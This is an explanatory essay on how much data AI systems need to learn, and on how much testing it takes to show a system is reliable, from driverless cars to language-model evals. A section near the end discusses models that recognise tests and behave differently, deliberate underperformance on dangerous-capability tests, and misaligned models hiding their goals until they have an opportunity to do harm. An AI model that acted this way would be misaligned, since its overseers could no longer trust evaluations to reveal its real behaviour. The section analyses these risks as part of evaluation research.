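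EfficientZero V2 (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this with four networks. The first compresses the screen into a short description, and the second predicts the next description and the reward for any action. The third proposes actions, and the fourth estimates the future score from each situation. Before it acts, the program uses these predictions to try out several sequences of actions and chooses the most promising. It then trains the third network to make such choices directly. It also searches old situations again with its improved networks, so that early experience stays useful after its way of playing has changed.

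The Atari 100k benchmark allows 100,000 decisions per game, about two hours of play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1, EfficientZero V2, by Wang and colleagues, had a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. The mean is higher because the program did extremely well on some games, so the median better represents a typical game. Across 66 tasks in Atari and simulated robotics, with 50,000 to 200,000 interactions each, EfficientZero V2 beat DreamerV3, the leading general method of the time, on 50. For comparison, Wang and colleagues cite a robot controller that needed nearly 100 million interactions to learn to turn objects using camera images.

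DreamerV3 also learns a world model. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 was the first program to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human data or a specially designed series of easier tasks. Every agent in the experiment found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play at 20 steps a second. Tests that removed different parts of the feedback showed that DreamerV3 depended mainly on learning to predict what it saw, and much less on rewards.

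Its successor, Dreamer 4, trained on 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play without playing the game itself (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). It first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players' actions and predict rewards, and finally practised by reinforcement learning in play simulated from its own predictions. Obtaining diamonds takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it after learning from recordings alone, though obtaining them at all is easier than obtaining them reliably. It used about a hundredth as much data as an earlier OpenAI agent trained on recordings.

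About 100 hours of video with the players' key presses recorded were enough for the world model to learn most of how actions affect the game. The remaining video, which was most of the total, could teach it what the world looks like and how objects behave without recorded key presses. This matters for robotics, where video is plentiful but recordings that include the exact motor commands are scarce.

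### Self-play, and the computation behind imagined experience

In chess and Go, the rules serve as a simulator, so the program does not have to learn one. AlphaZero could play as many games against itself as its developers' computers allowed. Self-play also keeps the feedback informative as the program improves. An opponent of equal strength wins about half the time, so the result of each game provides close to one bit of information. AlphaZero also trained on the moves its search preferred in every position, which gave it much more information than the results alone.

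AlphaZero played about 40 million games in this way. A learned model could reduce the number of real games, but Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, argues that simulated games still count towards the experience the method takes to become good at chess. If a program learned the rules from only 100 real games and simulated the other 39,999,900, that would help someone short of real data, but the method would still have taken 40 million games by Byrnes's count.

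The imagined games also take computation. A program that simulates 32 moves before each of 100,000 real decisions runs its world model 3.2 million times, not counting training or repeated searches of old situations. Dreamer 4 has 2 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 256 to 1,024 of Google's AI chips. Simulating experience makes sense when real experience is slow, dangerous or expensive. It makes less sense for programming tasks, where running the actual code is usually faster and more accurate than predicting its output with a large network. AI companies have therefore concentrated on tasks whose real environments take little computation to run.

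World models also make mistakes that add up over a long sequence of predictions. Wang and colleagues suspect that even the 15 steps that DreamerV3 imagines may be too many. An earlier Dreamer learned directly on physical robots, but the strongest results come from games and simulations with a clear score. Dreamer 4 could also learn from recordings, with the rewards marked, of players doing much of what it needed to do.

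For a month-long company project, there are no written rules for predicting how customers and colleagues will react. Recordings of such work rarely come with scores, and nobody has shown that a learned simulator can predict the work well enough for a model to practise with. A model that learns only from whether the project succeeded would get at most one bit of information a month.

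## What the comparison with human learners shows

People learn to run month-long projects after taking part in only a few, and they learn to speak from far less language than any leading AI model processes in training. In *More learning, less data*, Albert Gu argues that some algorithm, training objective, architecture or combination of these must therefore make it possible to learn from less data than current models need. The argument depends on how one counts a person's data and on how much prior structure people are born with.

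### How many words a person hears and reads

In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared how much data people and AI models learn from in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood. Patel puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A range of 10 trillion to 200 trillion would be 50,000 to a million times the human figure.

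Home recordings support the human figure. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) recorded families with microphones and cameras for up to the first 1,000 days of a child's life. When people were talking near the child, they typically spoke about 3,500 words an hour. At eight hours of such speech a day, a child would hear about 10 million words a year, or 185 million by age 18. Other studies found only a few million words a year from adults, which would make the gap larger.

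Young children need far fewer words than the adult total. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an estimate by Michael Frank, a cognitive scientist at Stanford, that toddlers begin to speak in sentences after 10 to 30 million words. Frank said that GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, would produce nonsense after training on 30 million words. The article draws on interviews by MIT Technology Review and does not report a new experiment.

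These ratios compare learners that reach different levels. A leading model can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about law, medicine and programming, which no person can do. Some of its trillions of training tokens are needed for that breadth, and nobody has measured how many a model would need to match the knowledge of one adult.

Patel therefore also compares how people and models learn a new skill after their general education. An educated person can learn a programming language without a hundred professors, but developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples for each skill they want a pretrained model to have. The difference is smaller when the material fits into a prompt, since a model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once.

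### What the genome can and cannot supply

Patel rejects the objection that evolution did the pretraining for humans, arguing that the genome is too small to hold a trained model. Its roughly 3 billion base pairs, each one of four letters, can store at most 750 megabytes. A model with 5 trillion 16-bit parameters takes up 10 terabytes, about 13,000 times as much. Patel concludes that evolution produced good training settings and a good loss function, and that people learn the equivalent of parameters during their lives.

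However, a model has learned less than the size of its parameter file suggests. Finzi and colleagues estimate from loss curves that a model extracts about 38 gigabytes of structure from 10 trillion tokens, and that estimate is probably several times too high. The genome is still too small to hold what a model learns, but only by a factor of perhaps ten to fifty. Part of the genome's capacity also goes to things other than the brain.

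A short description can still give a learner a very useful head start. A few lines of code make a convolutional network apply the same detector everywhere in an image, which greatly reduces the number of images it needs. The genome argument therefore rules out inheriting a large store of facts, but not inheriting an architecture, a drive to explore or a readiness to see the world as separate objects. Joshua Tenenbaum, quoted in MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *What children can teach us about building better AI*, holds that people are intelligent about simple things from the start and build on that.

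Some structure is present early in life. Technology Networks' *Babies Can Categorize Objects in Their Brains Earlier Than Previously Thought* describes a 2026 study that recruited 130 two-month-old babies and scanned their brains while they looked at pictures. The babies' brain activity already reflected categories such as cats and trees. The study can't show whether they were born with this ability or acquired it in their first two months.

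Either way, the small genome strengthens Gu's argument. If evolution's contribution fits into less than a gigabyte, it is compact enough for people to rediscover. Finding it may still take enormous computation, because natural selection tested variations over whole lifetimes for hundreds of millions of years.

### Whether sight and hearing make up the difference

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a reply to arguments like Patel's, argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. One objection is that counting words leaves out what children see, hear and touch. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, each carrying about 10 bits per second. Allowing for the overlap between the two eyes, the total is 12 million bits per second, or about 300 terabytes in the waking hours of the first 12 years. The 40 trillion tokens of a large text collection carry about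 20 terabytes at 4 bits per token. On this count, the child gets 15 times as much information as the model.

Patel puts a person's total sensory input at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. At 4 bits per token, the estimate for the eyes alone is more than 1,000 times higher. The two figures use different units, and neither measures how much a child can learn from the input. In the experiments on epiplexity, over 99% of the information in small photographs was random.

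People who lack a sense provide better evidence. Patel points out that blind people and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, and that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes makes the same point about people who are both deaf and blind. By his rough recollection, vision supplies over 99% of the sensory data that reaches the brain. He adds that a fair count would include the images that leading models train on.

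This evidence makes it unlikely that the sheer volume of sensory data explains human learning. A smaller amount of direct experience may still be essential, since deafblind people touch things, move around and communicate with others. A child can learn what "heavy" means by lifting a few objects, while a text model has to infer it from how people use the word.

### What a learner brings to a new task

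*Dissolving* also objects that many comparisons set people with years of experience against networks that start with random parameters. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed how much that experience matters by having people play a simple video game with ladders, keys and monsters, then changing its appearance but not the underlying game. In some versions, plain blocks replaced meaningful objects, or background textures hid which surfaces a player could stand on. When the researchers masked the main visual cues together, the time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising moves.

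Dubey and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning program on a smaller, related game. Removing the meaning of objects had little effect on the program, because it had never used that meaning. Prior knowledge thus gave people roughly a tenfold advantage in this game. That is a lower limit, since even in the hardest version players still understood space, cause and effect, and the persistence of objects.

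Planning in a learned model of the game can make up for some missing knowledge. EfficientZero V2, the program that learned Atari games from two hours of play, beat the human tester on 15 of 26 games. On nine others, the tester beat every deep reinforcement learning program in the comparison. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare, the tester scored about 70,000 points and EfficientZero V2 scored 100. A person recognises a door or a clue, but the program has to find useful actions by chance.

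The same distinction matters for learning to drive. Patel puts a teenager's practice at about 20 hours. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles using its driver-assistance system. At 30 miles an hour, those distances would take about 6.7 million and 330 million hours.

| Human experience counted | Hours | Waymo's driving compared with it | Tesla's driving compared with it |
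|---|---|---|---|
| Driving practice only | 20 | 330,000 times | 17 million times |
| All waking hours to age 16 | 93,000 | 70 times | 3,600 times |

Counting the teenager's life before learning to drive shrinks the gap by a factor of more than 4,000. The remaining ratios are rough because the companies do not train on every mile and Waymo also uses billions of simulated miles.

*Dissolving* attributes much of the remaining difference to the model's small size. Tesla's current car computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters of 4 bits each, while a human brain has about 150 trillion connections. On this account, more miles of driving data can make up for such a small model only up to a point.

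Byrnes replies that no existing algorithm, run on any affordable computer, could spend the equivalent of 18 years in games, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He argues that companies would have used such an algorithm if it existed, because that would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The other side's estimate, which nobody has tested, is that there is a 60% chance a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving.

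Size explains less of the gap for language. The brain has perhaps 15 times as many connections as the largest leading models have parameters, judging by rumours about their size. But by the Chinchilla law, even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed by a factor of only 7 to 8.5, which Patel rounds to ten. A tenfold reduction would shrink a 50,000-fold gap to 5,000-fold. This is not a strict limit, because the law fits poorly when data are scarce and nobody knows how many parameters one connection in the brain is equivalent to.

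### Training on as many words as a child hears

BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, removes the difference between the amount of language that models and children learn from. Participants train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, and a child has heard roughly 100 million words by the age of 12 or 13. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth round that adds Dutch and Chinese to English.

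The main grammar test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. The table shows the results *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports for two models trained on 100 million words. The second model learns how to divide words into pieces.

| Test | What it measures | Guessing | Standard GPT-2 design | Model that learns to divide words |
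|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Grammar | 50% | 74.7% | 78.2% |
| COMPS | Whether a member of a category shares its properties | 50% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| EWoK | Knowledge of the world | 50% | 54.4% | 55.4% |
| Entity tracking | Which objects are in a box after several moves | 20% | 16.9% | 22.3% |

Networks with no built-in grammar can therefore learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. The trillions of tokens in larger training sets mostly serve other purposes. These networks lack knowledge of objects and situations, which children also get from direct experience.

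Even the grammar scores overstate how closely the models match human learners. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, find that models trained on realistic amounts and kinds of text generally do worse than people on grammar tests. They also cite the argument that choosing between two sentences is easier than judging one alone, which people can do. The rules allow a model ten passes through the text, or up to a billion words in total, while a child hears each sentence once. The text also isn't always what children hear. Speech addressed to children made up only about 10% of the data for the winning model in 2024, and using more child-like text had mixed effects.

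In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) tested which other features of childhood might help. Many participants trained their models on easier text first, but the most effective entries changed the architecture or the training objective. In 2024, no entry trained on both images and text beat the organisers' own models, although the design of that part of the competition may partly explain this.

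The organisers also considered giving the models some tasks as plain prompts, without fine-tuning or worked examples, but concluded that models trained on so little text do not develop reliable in-context learning. They cite earlier work in which induction heads, the attention units that help a model continue a pattern, appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, 12 to 25 times the number of words a person meets by adulthood. The threshold probably depends on the data, since models trained on cellular automata developed such units after far fewer tokens. In-context learning is still one of the clearest differences between people and models given the same amount of text, because people can learn from a few examples long before adulthood.

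### Models trained on recordings of infants

Other researchers train a model on what an individual child saw or heard. MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI how kids* (2024) describes a 2024 experiment in which a New York University team trained a network on 600,000 frames and 37,500 utterances. These came from 61 hours of video recorded by one child's head camera, about 1% of the child's waking hours. Training made the network's representations of words and images more similar if they occurred together and less similar if they did not. The network learned to match words such as "ball" to the right objects.

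Understanding ordinary scenes is much harder. DonanımHaber's *En gelişmiş yapay zeka bile henüz bir bebek kadar zeki değil* reports on EgoBabyVLM, a test by Meta and three research institutions that uses about 1,000 hours of video from cameras worn by infants and young children. Advanced models did poorly on this untidy footage. The 2024 result therefore explains how some word meanings can be learned from little data, but not how a two-year-old understands people and physical events.

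The most detailed attempt comes from the Princeton project that recorded children's first 1,000 days. Raviv and colleagues modelled eight of the children, using 6 to 27 million words of speech from each home. Their network starts with random parameters and processes the speech in the order the child heard it. One part learns to divide sound into 512 recurring units, and another learns to predict which unit comes next. After training on the speech around a child called Coral in the study, the network could distinguish 38 of 39 English speech sounds. Coral understood 97 words from a standard list at 12 months, and the network learned the words on that list at a similar pace.

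Across all eight children, the network reached vocabulary milestones within 22 days of the child on average. This agreement is partly a result of the method, because Raviv and colleagues fitted the amount of repetition, the frequency of updates and the timing of word learning to each child's progress. They also replaced the noisy recordings with clean synthetic speech. A word counted as learned once the network had predicted its sound correctly 15 times, a test that did not cover the word's meaning.

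For each day, the network also had to process 25 to 30 times that day's amount of speech, combining new speech with replays of earlier days. When it processed the amount only once, it learned hardly any words. If a year's speech is 10 million words, 25 times that is 250 million. Raviv and colleagues compare this to the brain replaying experiences during sleep. The brain does replay experiences, but the study does not show that infants replay speech that often. Byrnes thinks such methods do little to explain the human advantage, since people take in little new experience while replaying a memory.

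The network learned far fewer words when it heard less speech. With 30% of Coral's daily speech, it learned 80 of the 649 words on the list by 24 months, and with 10% it learned none. The project shows that a child's surroundings contain enough information for a general learning method to pick up speech sounds and the forms of words. It does not yet cover grammar, conversation or meaning.

Recordings also leave out a child's choices. In the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, the researcher Caroline Rowland points out that children seek experiences by crawling towards toys, handling them and pointing at what interests them. This resembles active learning, whereas a network trained on recordings of the same child can't select its own data.

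### Opposite forecasts from the same gap

Patel concludes that people are on a different learning curve from current models. Byrnes agrees that something fundamental is missing, and guesses that a better algorithm could train a system with human-level intelligence from scratch on a single gaming chip. He bases this guess mainly on his estimate of how much computation the brain performs, and only partly on how little data people need. Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, infers that human-level AI is not near, because nobody knows how to make models learn from as little data as people do.

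The two views can both be true of today's systems, but they differ on how soon someone will find the missing method and how dangerous the result would be. A gap in data efficiency cannot settle the disagreement, because it shows that there is a method to find but not how hard it is to find.

*Dissolving* rejects both forecasts. It argues that learned world models, replay, synthetic data and larger networks can close most of the gap, but require more computation for each real example. Training a human-level system would then take at least 1,000 times the computation the best gaming chip can provide. Byrnes accepts that the brain could in principle be like a huge language model, but thinks it isn't, because it keeps learning throughout life and its circuits look nothing like a transformer's layers.

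The human example shows that learning from a few hundred million words is physically possible, but the way people learn might not run efficiently on today's chips. Companies also don't need to match human data efficiency before they can automate work. Patel notes that they can spread the data and computation for one training run over billions of uses, and *Dissolving* argues that a model needing 100 times as much data as a person could still replace many workers. People would keep an advantage in work that changes faster than a company can collect data and retrain its model.

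## How much test data it takes to show that a system is reliable

Before a company lets an AI system drive a car or do a worker's job unsupervised, it needs to verify that the system rarely fails. This means gathering enough evidence to state, with a chosen confidence, that the failure rate is below a limit. Built-in symmetry, pretraining and extra computation can greatly reduce the data needed for training, but they hardly affect the number of tests needed, which depends mainly on how reliable the company claims the system is.

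### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share p of the cases it meets in use, and testers try it on n such cases, picked independently and at random. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). If a system with failure rate p is to have no more than a 5% chance of passing them all, the testers need

n = ln 20 / p ≈ 3/p

tests. Conversely, n tests without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It takes 300 tests without a failure to support a limit of 1%, and 3,000 to support 0.1%.

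A confidence level of 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would pass the test less than 5% of the time. The probability that a system that passed meets the limit also depends on what the testers knew beforehand, so it may not be 95%.

The ln|H| term in the training guarantee disappears when testing a finished system, because there is only one rule to consider and ln 1 is zero. In the symptoms example, the training requirement rose from about 500 patients to 14.5 million when the learner considered every possible rule. In either case, testing the finished rule on about 60 new patients without an error is enough to show that it is wrong on less than 5% of patients.

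A failure during testing raises the limit that the same number of tests can support:

| Failures in n tests | Limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence | Tests needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7,800 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17,000 |

Testers have to fix the number of tests in advance, because stopping whenever the failure count looks good lowers the true confidence below 95%. To pass reliably, a system also needs a failure rate well below the limit, p. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3/p tests without a failure. If the rate is a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%.

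### Test miles for driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies these statistics to cars. In the United States in 2013, road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million, the number of miles driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

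| What the test has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

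The second row is much higher because measuring a rate requires seeing failures. The relative error of a count of x failures is about 1.96/√x, so measuring the rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths. The 11 billion miles in the last row give the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, while 5 billion miles would give it a 50% chance. Detecting an improvement of only 5% over human drivers would take 215 billion miles.

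By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas, almost the 275 million miles needed for deaths in the first row. The company still doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has driven too few miles in these areas to find a statistically significant difference. Even a fleet with a fifth of the national death rate would have only a 55% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. If testers instead planned for about 580 million miles and allowed up to two deaths, the same fleet would have an 87% chance of showing that its rate was below the national one.

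The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. By the rule for three failures, the true average could be as high as 7.8, so the reduction is at least about 87% if the human figure is exact. For crashes with any injury, the reduction is 82%, or about 183 crashes instead of 1,024. Evidence accumulates much faster than it does for deaths alone because human drivers on these streets have about 0.21 crashes with serious injuries or deaths per million miles, roughly 20 times the national death rate.

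The figures for human drivers are estimates. Waymo raises the figure for all injury crashes to account for the roughly 32% that people don't report to the police, but it makes no such correction for serious ones.

Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with driver assistance, but we can't use those miles to work out how often the car would have failed alone. A person was supervising the car, so the miles only show how often the car and driver failed together.

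### One failure in a billion hours

For systems that control aircraft or nuclear reactors, engineers may require fewer than one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this requirement takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. One copy of the system would need about 342,000 years, and 10,000 copies running together would need 34 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers an even stricter standard, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this standard would run for 10 billion hours on average before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average to see one failure, and such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely use more than ten copies.

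Engineers may not be able to avoid the wait by fixing each bug that testing reveals and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the standard after testers had removed 23 bugs. But the last of these would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second.

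Systems that act rarely are an exception because they can be tested much faster than they are used. If a program receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected test time is 1.3 years instead of more than a million. Developers of language models can likewise run many requests at once, far faster than users would send them. But someone still has to decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

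Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If every failure rate seems equally plausible before the test, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of another s hours without one is t/(t + s). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 1% chance of lasting another 100,000. A claim that a system will run without failing for much longer than it was tested therefore has to rest mostly on other evidence.

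### Measuring accuracy to within one point

Developers of language models usually want to know how often a model is right, so a limit on its failure rate is not enough. Hoeffding's bound, named after the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, gives the number of questions they need. If a model answers n independent questions, the probability that its score differs from its true accuracy by t or more is at most

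2·e^(−2nt²)

Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

If t is one percentage point and δ is 0.05, n is about 18,400. Halving the margin of error t takes four times as many questions, but halving the limit in the rule of three takes only twice as many tests.

Hoeffding's bound holds for any true accuracy a. The usual approximation, 1.96²·a(1 − a)/t², gives smaller test sizes, about 9,600 questions if the model is right half the time and 3,500 if it is right 90% of the time.

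Many well-known tests are much smaller. One year's AIME has 30 questions, so a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points in either direction. With 500 questions, the margin is still about 4.4 points.

Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, set out how to report this uncertainty in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). An evaluation, or eval, is a set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Miller recommends publishing a standard error with every score. The margin of error is about twice the standard error, which is

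√((V_q + V_a/K) / n)

Here V_q is the variance in difficulty between questions, V_a is the variance between a model's attempts at the same question, and K is the number of attempts. Suppose V_q is 0.15 and V_a is 0.10 on a 30-question exam. One attempt per question gives a standard error of 9.1 points, and unlimited attempts reduce it only to 7.1 because the exam still has only 30 questions.

Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. The correlation between leading models' scores was between 0.3 and 0.7 on popular tests, so comparing them this way reduces the number of questions needed by 30% to 70%.

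### Related questions, reused tests and leaked answers

All these formulas count independent questions. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. With m questions per passage and a correlation of ρ between their scores, the number of questions needed rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)·ρ

With ten questions per passage and a correlation of 0.5, a test needs 5.5 times as many questions, or about 53,000 instead of 9,600. Miller found that accounting for related questions could more than triple the standard error on popular tests. A test with three times the standard error needs nine times as many questions for the same precision. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released HiBayES, a statistical method for tests that have few questions or group related questions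 together.

Reusing a test brings back the ln|H| term. If M models take the same test and a developer picks the best, the measured accuracy has to be close to the true one for all of them at once. Hoeffding's bound then requires

n = ln(2M/δ) / (2t²)

For 1,000 models, this is about 53,000 questions. Picking the model with the best score also favours models that were lucky on the test. If 100 models each had a true accuracy of 50%, took a 500-question test and made independent errors, the highest score would be about 55.6% on average.

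The problem can be much worse if developers use each result to decide what to build next. A thousand results that each show only "better" or "not better" could lead them to any of 2^1000 models, and a guarantee that covers all of them requires about 3.5 million questions. In practice, reuse has done much less damage. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. Models that had done better on the old tests generally did better on the new ones, which is hard to explain if developers had mainly learned to exploit the old tests.

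Leaked questions can inflate a model's score. If a model saw a tenth of the questions and answers during training, it may get all of these right, so a true accuracy of 60% would be measured as 64%. Adding more questions with the same share of leaks would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. If testers know which questions leaked, they can start with about 20,500 questions and have 18,400 left after removing the leaked ones. If they don't know, they may have to write a new test.

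Asking more questions also can't correct for how testers ask and grade them. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports advice that Anthropic published in November 2026. The company warned that results can change when developers switch between multiple-choice and open questions or reorder the answer options. It recommended reporting statistical uncertainty, documenting the set-up so that others can reproduce it, and checking AI graders against human experts. If a grader misses a fifth of all failures, for example, the rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3.75/n.

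### When use differs from the tests

Even a test with no leaks, perfect grading and thousands of independent questions measures performance only on cases like its own. The new ImageNet photographs came from nearly the same procedure as the old ones, yet the models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, over ten times the one-point margin that 18,400 questions would guarantee. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder images.

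A system's overall failure rate is the average of its rates in different situations, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 ordinary cases and once in 100 unusual ones. If the tests contain only ordinary cases but a tenth of real cases are unusual, the failure rate in use is about 11 times the measured one, and testing more ordinary cases would not reveal the difference.

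Crash rates depend heavily on driving conditions, as Waymo's data show. In the areas where Waymo operates, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The company therefore adjusts its human benchmark to reflect where its cars drive most. Its comparison excludes freeways, and none of the five areas it covers gets much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also say the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

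These conditions are changing. In July 2026, Waymo said it would soon start driving without a person at the wheel in four more cities, including snowy Denver, and was testing its software in a new car model. It is also preparing for London and Singapore, where people drive on the left. The 271.3 million miles are relevant to these places, but the rule of three can't be used to calculate how relevant.

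Software updates raise the same difficulty because, strictly, a changed system is a new system, and its count of failure-free miles starts at zero. A fleet driving 5 million miles a week would need 55 weeks to complete 275 million miles, and its developers couldn't change the software in that time. Waymo's comparison pools all the versions it has used. This is reasonable for measuring how the service as a whole has affected road safety, but it can't show that the latest version is as safe as the earlier ones. Waymo relies on a separate review before each release.

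*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, describes attempts to work out how much old evidence is worth after a car or its use changes. Its author concludes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

### Models that recognise a test

A car's brakes work the same way whether or not anyone is testing them. A language model may notice signs that a situation is artificial, such as made-up data, and behave differently. If it recognises a share r of the tests and never fails when it does, only the other tests provide evidence, and the rule of three becomes

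failure rate < 3 / ((1 − r)·n)

If the model recognises 90% of the tests, testers need ten times as many. If it recognises all of them, no number is enough.

Nobody knows r for current models. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Recognition of tests also seems to be increasing in OpenAI's models. OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did.

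Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an experiment on models that often reason about how a test works. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. How a model interprets the test's purpose may help explain this. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they gave the wrong failure rates.

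Comparing models is not enough when a single failure could be catastrophic. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might hide this until it has an opportunity to do serious harm. A million tests without misaligned behaviour would support an upper limit of three cases per million. At a billion requests a day, that limit would still allow 3,000 cases daily, even if the model had not recognised any of the tests as tests.

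METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's evidence on the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the company that this risk was probably low as of July 2026. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively brief and relied only on the company's internal report. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. That reason gets weaker as the models become more capable.

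## Reducing the test burden with structure, targeted tests and prior evidence

By the rule of three, a driverless car has to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no more deadly than human drivers. That figure applies when testers drive in ordinary traffic and have no other evidence about the car. They need fewer tests if they seek out dangerous situations, use prior evidence, or prove some properties mathematically.

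### Testing where failure is likely

Nearly every mile of driving is uneventful and reveals almost nothing about crashes. In importance sampling, testers make dangerous situations more common than they really are and then correct the result. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x in normal traffic, q(x) its probability in the test, and f(x) the chance that the car crashes in it. The crash rate in normal traffic is

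Σ P(x)·f(x)

= Σ q(x)·[P(x)/q(x)]·f(x)

The second line only multiplies and divides by q(x), which turns the average over normal traffic into an average over the test. Testers can therefore count each crash in the test as P(x)/q(x) of a crash. The estimate is right on average as long as every situation in which the car could crash has some chance of appearing in the test.

Suppose another driver cuts in sharply on one trip in 10,000, and the tested car crashes on 1% of those trips and on no others. Its crash rate is one in a million trips. Estimating this rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, takes about 30 crashes, or 30 million ordinary trips. If testers stage a cut-in on every second trip, they see 30 crashes in about 6,000 trips. Cut-ins are then 5,000 times as common as in ordinary driving, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash, which again gives a rate of one in a million.

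Real traffic has too many possible situations for anyone to set q(x) by hand, so Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to set it. Most of the simulated cars imitate recorded human driving, and the network sets the probability that one of them makes a hostile move at any moment. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on a related task because crashes were too rare to learn from. Feng and colleagues therefore discarded all moments when no crash was close, which made up over 99% of the data.

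| Setting | Tests needed in ordinary traffic | Tests needed in trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

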